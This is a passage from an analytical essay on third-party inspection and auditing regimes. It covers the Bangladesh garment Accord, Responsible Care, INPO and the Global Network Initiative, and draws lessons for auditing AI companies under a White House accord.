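This disaster illustrates how the terms of the model can move in the wrong direction together, though a single case can't establish how often inspectors give way to clients. After Vale replaced a firm that would not sign, the next one could reasonably put *p* close to 1. No independent engineer repeated the stability analysis before the certificate took effect, so *q* was low. *D* turned out to be enormous, but only because the dam collapsed. A rule requiring firms to tell the regulator when they replace an inspector, and to pass on the first inspector's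 conclusions, would have given the authorities a warning in time to act.

### When reputation keeps inspectors honest

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that an inspector's reputation is her most valuable asset, because she may lose all her other clients if she is caught hiding a fault for one. Suppose she has *n* clients, each worth *V*, and would lose all of them if caught. Then *D* equals *nV*, and hiding a fault is profitable only when *n* is smaller than *p*/*q*. With the earlier values of *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, an inspector hides the fault if she has fewer than ten clients and reports it if she has more.

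On this reasoning, large inspection firms should be more honest than small ones. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the Accord would have fewer than ten clients. A large accounting firm would have more reason to be honest if a scandal in its AI work also drove away clients elsewhere. This assumes that those clients would leave, but a client that wants an easy audit may be glad to learn that its inspector overlooks problems.

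In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues looked for evidence that reputation mattered in the same Gujarat market. They could measure the accuracy of 17 of the 45 audit firms at plants that had chosen their own auditor. Fifteen reported less pollution than the re-inspectors found, but the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were roughly accurate. Most plants wanted low readings, so it is surprising that accurate auditors found work.

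More accurate auditors may have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, or 12% of the average price, but with so few auditors this difference could easily be chance. The evidence on penalties is firmer. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or loss of electricity. Duflo and colleagues think cleaner plants hired reputable auditors as a signal to the regulator, whose head said the agency knew which auditors were good.

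If that is right, reputation worked for part of the market because the regulator could tell which auditors were accurate, could punish, and treated plants with good auditors more leniently. This gave clean plants a reason to pay for accuracy, while dirty plants, which had no such reason, bought the cheap reports that made up most of the market. An AI company with strong safeguards might similarly choose a strict auditor to impress customers or a government, but the company with the weakest safeguards, which the public most needs inspected, would have the least interest in doing so.

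The number of inspectors in the market also matters. Duflo and colleagues note that inspectors have better incentives in a concentrated market, where each has more to lose and clients have fewer alternatives. Results from the New York exhaust tests also suggest this. But a handful of firms have long dominated both credit rating and the auditing of large companies' accounts in the United States, and the researchers conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

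## How did jointly governed, publicly reported inspection work in Bangladesh's garment factories?

In May 2013, within weeks of the collapse of the Rana Plaza building, a group of clothing brands signed a five-year agreement with trade unions to inspect the factories that supplied them in Bangladesh. Private auditors had visited Rana Plaza in each of the previous two years. Under the new agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, neither a factory nor the brand that bought from it could choose the inspector, and the inspector had to publish every report. (The Bangladesh Accord is unrelated to the White House Accord of 2026.)

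### What the private auditors had checked

Rana Plaza, a multi-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,130 people. Many of them had been sewing clothes for Joe Fresh, a line sold by Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Loblaw's code of conduct required suppliers to obey the law and keep a safe workplace, and the company had hired Bureau Veritas, a French inspection company, to check that they did.

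*Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) reports that Loblaw could have ordered an audit of the building's structure but chose a "basic audit" that excluded it. Even so, in 2011 and 2012 the auditors reported 30 violations of the code at New Wave, Loblaw's supplier in the building. New Wave had not produced a business licence, and the 2011 report included photographs of floors illegally added on top of the original offices and shops. Loblaw did not follow up on any of the violations.

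These auditors reported the faults to their client, Loblaw, whereas the inspector in the earlier model hides a fault to keep a client. Loblaw ignored the faults and had no duty to show the reports to the people who worked in the building.

Another company, TÜV Rheinland (not the TÜV SÜD that certified the Brumadinho dam), audited a different factory in Rana Plaza in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinational companies, survivors and labour groups alleged that its report described the building's construction quality as good. The German government office that handled the complaint did not hold the company responsible, because the building's structure was outside the scope of the audit. TÜV Rheinland's own account of the case, *Bangladesh* (2018), adds that auditors of working conditions have no expertise in structural engineering. That is a fair defence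 for missing structural defects, but it doesn't explain why the report would have praised the construction.

Survivors and victims' families also sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario and lost. The appeal court held in 2018 that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty on structural safety because it had never undertaken to inspect for the structural hazard that killed them (Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*).

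On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, where auditors had checked fire safety. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions (Zaheer, 2012, *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*). The standard covers nine areas, including health and safety, yet the fire trapped hundreds of workers in a building with barred windows and one open exit (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*). KiK, a German clothing chain that bought from the factory, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that independent auditors had checked the factory four times, until they found no remaining fire-safety problems.

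RINA maintained that the factory met the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. This could be true of the exits, because a manager can unlock a door for an audit and lock it again the next day, but it is harder to believe of the window bars. Either way, KiK had a clean certificate for a factory that workers could not escape from when it caught fire.

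### How brands and unions shared control

Labour groups had tried to set up a binding scheme before Rana Plaza collapsed. In 2011 they negotiated with the American companies Gap and PVH, and later with the German retailer Tchibo. Gap helped write the text but then would not sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups that took part in the talks. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed the Bangladesh Accord with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed (International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*).

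The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave control to a steering committee on which brands and unions had equal numbers of seats, up to three each. Its neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. The committee tried to reach consensus and otherwise decided by majority, so neither side could outvote the other by itself. The text does not specify whether the chair could vote to break a tie. Without that vote, a tie would block the proposal. Factory owners and the government had places only on an advisory board.

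The committee appointed the chief safety inspector, who could not work for a company, union or factory at the same time. After that, the committee could not interfere with the inspector's work, including the timing of inspections and the publication of reports, unless there was "clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence". In the earlier model, this brought *p*, the chance that the inspector loses a client by reporting honestly, close to zero. The protection was incomplete because the committee still set the inspector's pay and reviewed the inspector's performance. But a brand that disliked a report would have needed support from committee members who did not represent brands to do anything about it.

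The brands paid for the scheme, though they did not own the factories. Each brand's fee was proportional to the volume of clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to a maximum of $500,000 a year. If *B* is the programme's budget and *s* is the brand's share of all the signatories' purchases, the basic fee is

min(*sB*, $500,000)

If the budget were $10 million, for example, a brand that made 2% of the purchases would pay $200,000. One that made 8% would pay the maximum of $500,000 instead of $800,000, and other brands or outside donors would have to cover the difference. Smaller buyers had to pay a minimum contribution. A brand's fee did not depend on what the inspectors found, and the brand couldn't save money by choosing a cheaper audit.

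Not every factory got the full programme. Each brand sorted its suppliers into three tiers:

- Tier 1 factories, which made at least about 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi clothing, received inspections, mandatory repairs and fire-safety training.
- Tier 2 factories, the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, received inspections and mandatory repairs. Tiers 1 and 2 together had to make at least about 65% of its clothing.
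- Tier 3 factories, which filled small or occasional orders, received a limited inspection for serious dangers. If inspectors found a high risk, the factory joined Tier 2.

A brand could also submit the results of its own inspections if the chief inspector judged them thorough enough. Programme staff still had to inspect each factory at least once.

### From a finding to a repair

The agreement set out what had to happen after an inspector entered a factory:

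1. Staff whom the chief inspector had selected examined the factory's structure, wiring and fire safety.
2. Within two weeks, the chief inspector sent a written report to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any unions there, the brands and the steering committee. If workers were in severe and imminent danger, the inspector told these parties immediately.
3. Within six weeks at most, the inspector published the report together with the factory's corrective action plan, a dated list of faults and repairs.
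4. The brands required the factory to complete the repairs by fixed dates. If it had to close for this work, it kept its workers employed and paid for up to six months.
5. If the factory refused, each signatory that bought from it sent a notice, then a warning, and finally stopped buying.

Under these rules, photographs of Rana Plaza's illegal floors would have reached the unions within two weeks and the public soon afterwards.

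The 2013 text sets no timetable for re-inspection, but inspectors evidently return often. By August 2026, they had carried out more than 76,000 inspections in Bangladesh, where the programme then covered 1,759 factories, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. That is about 43 inspections per factory, although some were probably at factories that have since left the programme.

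Workers could also report dangers to the chief inspector confidentially. At least half the members of each factory's safety committee had to be workers chosen by a union or by election. Brands had to make their suppliers respect workers' right to refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. New Wave's workers had needed that right when managers ordered them back into Rana Plaza despite public warnings about the building.

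A published finding doesn't always lead to a prompt repair. At Mount Fuji Textiles, a factory in the scheme's newer Pakistan programme, inspectors found several lockable gates that could trap workers in an emergency. In April 2026 the factory's public corrective action plan still listed the fault as unresolved (FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*). Inspectors had also found lockable gates and exits blocked by stored goods at Kamal Mills, another Pakistani factory, and those faults were still unresolved too. Removing a lock costs little compared with strengthening a column, so money is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

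Campaigners used these public records to pressure the factories' customers, the Polish fashion group LPP and the German brand Hugo Boss. The 2013 agreement would have made this a little harder, because it published only a combined list of suppliers and kept confidential which brand bought from which factory. Campaigners had to find that information elsewhere, such as in a brand's own supplier list.

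### How the unions could hold a brand to its promise

The factories never signed the Bangladesh Accord, but their customers did, so a factory that refused repairs could lose all of those customers at once. Until 2019, if a factory reached the final penalty stage, the brands also had to stop buying from every other factory under the same ownership, according to *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two other labour-rights groups.

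This pressure works only if the brands apply it even when they want to keep a cheap supplier. A brand or union could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

IndustriALL and UNI used this procedure in 2016 against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time or helped make those repairs affordable. Both brands settled before the arbitrators ruled. In January 2018 the second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

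The settlements left open who should pay for repairs. Under the 2013 agreement, each brand had to negotiate commercial terms that made it "financially feasible" for its suppliers to maintain safe factories. It could also offer loans, invest jointly, find donors or pay for the work directly, but the agreement required none of these in particular. For the first two years, the brand had to keep its orders at their earlier volume if this was commercially viable. A brand could thus argue that its normal prices already left suppliers enough money for fire doors. Although inspectors checked whether factories had these doors, nobody checked whether the prices covered them.

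### Repairs, wages and jobs

By October 2018, inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations in the factories under the Bangladesh Accord and confirmed that factories had repaired about 90% of them. The figures appear in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an opinion piece by a Bangladeshi manufacturer who credits the scheme with enforcing repairs on a scale new to the industry. By 31 August 2026, the number of findings had risen to almost 294,000, and Textalks reports average repair progress of 81%.

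If 81% of all findings are closed, factories have repaired about 238,000 faults and about 56,000 remain, compared with roughly 12,000 in 2018. New factories and new kinds of inspection add faults to the list, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that owners have become slower at repairs. A completion rate also doesn't show which repairs are unfinished, and a factory that has completed 90% of its list may still lack a working fire alarm. Thirteen years after it began as a five-year programme, the scheme acknowledges that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories have outstanding hazards.

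The inspections also don't cover the whole industry. The 1,759 factories employ 2.8 million people, while the industry provides more than 4 million jobs, according to a column on VoxEU. The 2013 agreement counted subcontractors among a brand's suppliers, but it relied on the brand to list them, and a brand can't list a workshop that its supplier hides. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Rana Plaza* describes a sector with many "unregistered" factories, whose safety standards were so doubtful that trade associations reportedly restricted membership to keep them out. Hidden subcontracting would not have excluded New Wave, because Loblaw knew about the factory and had approved it as a subcontractor.

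The best evidence on workers comes from *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023). It uses national surveys from before and after the collapse to compare garment workers with a synthetic control group, a combination of other industries used to estimate what would have happened to the garment sector without the reforms. Working conditions improved. Women's wages rose at first but fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract, according to an earlier summary of the research by Bossavie and colleagues.

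The study measures the combined effect of everything that followed the disaster, including a higher minimum wage, the inspections, and brands' growing reluctance to use small subcontractors. It therefore can't isolate the Bangladesh Accord's contribution. Factories may have recovered part of the cost of repairs by paying workers less, since wages are easier to reduce than the price of cotton. But wages would also follow this pattern if inflation eroded the new minimum wage.

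Critics also worried about job losses. *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argued that the pressure after Rana Plaza had led multinationals to move operations out of the country. Some may have left, and exports might have grown faster without the inspections, but there was no general exodus. In 2017 Bangladesh exported about $28.1 billion of clothing and was still the world's second-largest garment exporter.

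### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

In 2013, 29 companies, including Gap, Walmart and Target, set up a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and required repairs. But the companies gave up much less control, because no union was a party to the agreement and so none could take a member to arbitration for breaking it.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 and reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, slightly more than the Bangladesh Accord's figure for that year. The comparison is rough because both schemes reported their own figures and some factories supplied members of both. Still, it gives no reason to think that the unions' seats in the Accord made the average repair happen faster. The unions' powers should matter most when a brand does not want to press a supplier, and there may be few such cases among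 the tens of thousands of repairs in the average. The Alliance also worked alongside the stricter Accord, and its members would have looked bad if their factories had fallen far behind.

A 2013 amendment to Bangladesh's labour law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance enforced this rule among its suppliers, and a randomised trial tested the effect. In International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*, a researcher describes working with the Alliance to choose at random which factories went through its six-month enforcement programme. Those factories complied better with the law and became slightly safer, with no measurable loss of wages or jobs. The trial shows that pressure from buyers can make factories obey a law that the state enforces poorly. It did not compare different ways of governing the buyers.

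### The handover in 2020

Factory owners had no vote in a scheme that could cut them off from some 200 customers. In 2018, owners who had lost those customers brought court cases, and the government of Sheikh Hasina, then prime minister, threatened to shut the scheme down. Their objection had some merit, because a committee of foreign brands and unions, chaired by a United Nations agency, could decide whether a Bangladeshi factory was fit to sell to much of the world's clothing market. Bangladeshi unions helped govern the scheme, and the 2013 agreement promised to work with the national fire-safety plan, but Bangladesh's government had no vote either.

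A group of 250 investors who defended the scheme wanted it to continue until Bangladesh had built the capacity to take over (Just Style), and the 2025 memo also describes public regulation as the long-term goal. But in May 2019 the steering committee signed an agreement with the main factory owners' association, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), to hand the programme's Bangladeshi operations to a new private body rather than a public regulator.

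The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over in June 2020 and inherited the old office's staff, equipment and inspection work. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board. Under the old arrangement, the brands could not win a vote without the chair or a union. On the new board, brands and factory owners can outvote the unions whenever they agree, and they share an interest in keeping production cheap and on time.

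The brands still have legal duties under a successor agreement, the International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, which they and the unions announced in August 2021. They renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more. By September 2026 it had a record 300 signatories, which together bought about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. In Bangladesh, though, the brands fulfil their duties through the council, and the International Accord's own staff have no authority over the council.

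In Pakistan, the scheme kept the original division of power between brands and unions. The programme began in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. By August 2026 it covered 452 factories with about 522,000 workers, and inspectors had identified more than 40,000 risks (Textalks' *Pakistan accord marks 14 years since Baldia fire*). More than 100 brands renewed their commitment for 2026, but four that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not sign (IndustriALL). A brand that has signed can be taken to arbitration, but it can leave when the agreement expires.

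### Whether independence survived

The 2025 memo is the most detailed attempt to find out. In it, the Clean Clothes Campaign, the Worker Rights Consortium and the Maquila Solidarity Network compared the council's public records with government trade data. These groups are not neutral, since they helped create the original scheme and want the unions to regain half the votes, but much of their evidence comes from the council itself.

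They found that the council moved fewer factories towards cut-off each year:

| Stage | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | Not given | 99 | 32 | 18 |
| Cut off from signatory brands | 24 | 17 | 12 | 5 |

(The second row adds up to 58, though the memo elsewhere counts 57 factories cut off by October 2024.) The number could have fallen because the worst factories had already made repairs or left, but the council had also changed the rules. A factory that had missed its deadlines could now get an extra grace period if it showed "willingness" or had corrected 90% of its original faults, which almost all factories had. Minutes of a March 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to leave the warning process. This suggests that weaker enforcement caused at least part of the fall.

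The penalty also became weaker. In the 2019 agreement, the steering committee gave up the immediate penalty for other factories under the same ownership. In return, the owners' associations promised to withdraw a customs permit from any factory that the scheme cut off, so that it could not export to other buyers. If the associations failed to do this within four weeks, the brands were to stop buying from the owner's other factories. The associations missed the deadline for every factory cut off between the handover and June 2023, taking more than 13 months on average, but the council never imposed the penalty on the owners' other factories.

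At least 44 of the 57 factories were still exporting more than 60 days after the council cut them off, and at least 13 of them shipped to brands that had promised not to buy from them. The Clean Clothes Campaign and its co-authors took these figures from shipping records, so the figures depend less on the groups' judgement than the claim about weaker warnings does. This is not very surprising, because the 2019 agreement asked the owners' associations to punish their own members.

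Boiler inspections were also slow. According to the memo, boiler explosions have become the leading cause of death in Bangladeshi garment factories, partly because the original scheme had reduced the risks from fire and collapse. By December 2024, four years after the council started its boiler programme, it had not completed inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. In January 2025, a boiler that the council had not reported inspecting exploded at HDF Apparels, a factory in the programme, and injured at least 30 workers.

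Brands shared the blame for this delay with factory owners, and it started before the owners had seats. The steering committee decided in June 2019 to inspect boilers everywhere, but factories refused to cooperate and some brands argued that pressing ahead would antagonise the BGMEA. Unions had equal seats, but the brands still stalled when they feared for their supply. The council later agreed to hire 27 more engineers, after repeated requests from union representatives and campaigners.

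The complaints system also shows signs of pressure. Council staff told the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank, that indirect pressure from employers and government agencies kept them from resolving complaints as actively as before. The council's reports describe employers' representatives contacting staff outside the formal process and asking them not to tell the brands about allegations. Even so, the system expanded in May 2026 to take a wider range of concerns from workers at all the factories it covers (Just Style).

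The BGMEA rejects the criticism. It says the council gives brands, manufacturers and unions an equal voice (Textile Focus' *BGMEA’s observations on the concerns of Accord Witness Signatories about RSC’s Functionality*), and it has accused the global unions of spreading misinformation. The memo does not blame the council's senior staff, and describes their work as competent within the limits that the board sets. The inspectors may well have kept most of their independence in their daily work after the handover, but the board became less willing to act on their findings.

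The current Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026, and in September its signatories were preparing to negotiate a renewal. The campaigners want factory owners removed from decisions about inspections, complaints and penalties, and at least half of the board's seats returned to workers' representatives.

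## What other inspection designs have industries tried?

The Bangladesh Accord gave unions a share of control and published its inspectors' reports, and few industries go that far. American chemical companies made safety promises for years without any outside inspection. Nuclear operators inspect one another in private, internet companies let human-rights groups vote on confidential assessments, and listed companies hire auditors whom a public body then inspects. All four alternatives to the Accord have run for more than 15 years, so each has a track record.

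### Responsible Care: promises without inspection

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with it, because most of the public did not distinguish between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. In 1988 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), launched Responsible Care, a programme it required every member to join.

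Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another. AI companies that wanted to penalise a rival could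 face the same legal limits.

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because US law requires plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their company belongs to the programme. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership among these companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

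A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by the number of pounds a plant may spill before it must take emergency action, which is one for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol. A plant's score is the sum of these ratios, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's score from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far the real score was above or below the prediction.

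Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their branch or belonged to a dirtier branch. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than before the programme began, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing activists' attention to the companies outside it.

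The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them seem to pollute more.

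A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), better accounted for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted whether a plant's owner would be a member from facts that should not affect that plant's own pollution, such as the characteristics of the owner's other plants. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The size of the estimate depends on the method. An early draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. None of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

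The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore had more reason to keep their promises about accidents than those about emissions.

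### Responsible Care after certification

The association tried a mild form of inspection in 1996 by letting members review one another's management systems. These reviews did not check whether a company was obeying the law. In 1992, a consumer group, the Public Interest Research Group, had asked 192 member plants nine questions by telephone about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and few answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, after the peer reviews had begun, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

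In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors, which took effect in 2005. Today more than 250 companies in the United States take part, and each must renew its certificate every three years (American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*). Auditors visit each company's headquarters and a fraction of its plants. A national accreditation body approves and monitors the audit firms, but each company chooses which approved firm audits it. One certifier, SAI Global, offers new clients an account manager who handles "contract negotiation", according to its brochure.

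*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used this change to test what outside inspection adds. It compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, 821 plants in total, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents and found no significant effect. The accident result is weak evidence because serious accidents are rare. Even the 2014 version of the study, with a larger sample, counted only 150 in 16 years, so the comparison could have missed a moderate improvement. The data in both studies also end in 2010, after two rounds of certification.

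The auditee-pays model may explain part of this disappointing result. But I would expect little change even from perfectly honest auditors, given what they examine. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, they review a company's goals and records, watch its staff at work and interview them. They then report where the company departs from the required management system or its own rules. A company with modest goals can pass, as it could under the White House Accord.

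Andrew King later took a kinder view of the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says the industry showed some initial resistance to his study but then responded constructively, adding outside verification and a way to discipline members. He also cites newer research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it can't show what certification achieved.

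The American Chemistry Council reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 (*Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, 2025). Without a comparison with other companies, this is little evidence of the Responsible Care programme's effect. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, but emissions from companies outside the programme fell faster.

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. King and Lenox had seen the danger that companies sharing a reputation can gain merely by changing what people think of them, whereas fishermen sharing a fishery gain only if there are more fish.

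### INPO: confidential peer review

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. It has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive explains that the utilities pay for the institute and their chief executives make up its board.

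Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*), even though the design looks weak on paper because the inspected companies control INPO and the public can't read its reports.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who know where a struggling plant is likely to cut corners. The team documents any serious gap it finds, along with the causes, as an "area for improvement", and INPO follows the repair. Between visits, every plant reports the same set of operating data, which INPO uses to place it in one of four monitoring categories. Just under 70% of plants are now in the category that needs the least attention.

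INPO has traditionally also graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the other utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance was compulsory. The chairman of American Electric Power said he always knew how his company's two reactors were doing, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. A chief executive can dismiss a consultant's report as too cautious, but doing so is harder in front of people who run the same kind of plant and received better grades.

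A bad grade can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, has required its members to belong to INPO and has taken the grades into account when setting premiums. Camacho reports that insurers still use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Unlike most other payers, an insurer loses money if an inspector overlooks a fault, so it wants an accurate grade.

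The NRC's power to shut down plants backs up INPO's peer pressure. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox borrow. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure achieved little until the NRC acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years when the NRC closed the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year INPO sent the owner's board a scathing report, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox also report that INPO twice chose to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

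### Can inspection work without public reports?

The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, and its plants have become much more reliable. According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a model in 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also became stricter after 1979 and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, unlike in the chemical industry.

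INPO's reviewers have also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Defenders of confidential review argue that staff speak more freely to fellow engineers if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. I find this plausible, and Nieh's remark about intrusiveness supports it. But the NRC also keeps its own inspectors at every plant and publishes their reports, so the public has never had to depend on INPO's confidential reviews alone. INPO is therefore evidence that private inspection can add to public inspection, but not that it can replace it.

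Even INPO gives outsiders some power in one area, the mandatory accreditation of utilities' training programmes. A panel of five decides every six years whether to renew each accreditation. Three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC reviews the process every year.

Two other conditions made INPO's task easier. For much of its history, regulated utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they had little reason to hide good practice from one another. They also knew that an accident anywhere could close plants everywhere. According to an account published by the NRC, the industry took the unusual step of overseeing INPO while giving it authority to press individual members for change.

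New reactor companies are now testing whether INPO's approach works among competitors. Nine are building reactors under a federal pilot programme, and by April 2026 only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Start-ups guard their designs from rivals, and INPO has had to negotiate confidentiality agreements with some before they would talk. AI companies are more like these start-ups than like the utilities of 1979, although an accident at one AI company could hurt the rest.

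The regulator, the NRC, also plans fewer inspections of its own, and Nieh has justified this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture has depended on the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

INPO is probably the best example of companies "policing each other", which is what President Trump said the signatories of the White House Accord would do. INPO's utilities lend each other inspectors, see each other's grades and share an insurer. The Accord requires none of this, and no regulator with the power to close a facility backs its auditors.

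### The Global Network Initiative: a vote for outsiders

Governments order internet companies to block content and hand over users' data, and these orders can lead to abuse even when they are legal locally. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly based on account information from Yahoo. Three years later Yahoo, Google and Microsoft founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human-rights groups, academics and investors. Its members promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments make such demands, for example by interpreting orders narrowly.

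Companies hold half of the seats on GNI's board, the other groups share the other half, and the chair is independent. The board accredits assessors after checking their competence and independence. Each company then picks an accredited assessor and pays for the work. The assessor reviews the company's policies and examines a selection of real cases, such as a demand to remove a video or identify a user.

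The assessor's report goes to the board, which decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to carry out the principles and is improving. If the board decides it is not, it can place the company under special review and eventually expel it. GNI publishes the board's conclusion and a summary of the assessments, usually with the details of individual cases removed. The public therefore learns less than it would from a factory report in Bangladesh, but human-rights groups can read and question material that companies would never publish.

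In the assessment rounds GNI reported on in 2014, 2016 and 2020, the board approved every company it considered. The members may have behaved well, since companies that expect to fail have no reason to join. It's also possible that "good-faith efforts" is an easy standard, or that board members are reluctant to condemn a company they have to work with. The approvals alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

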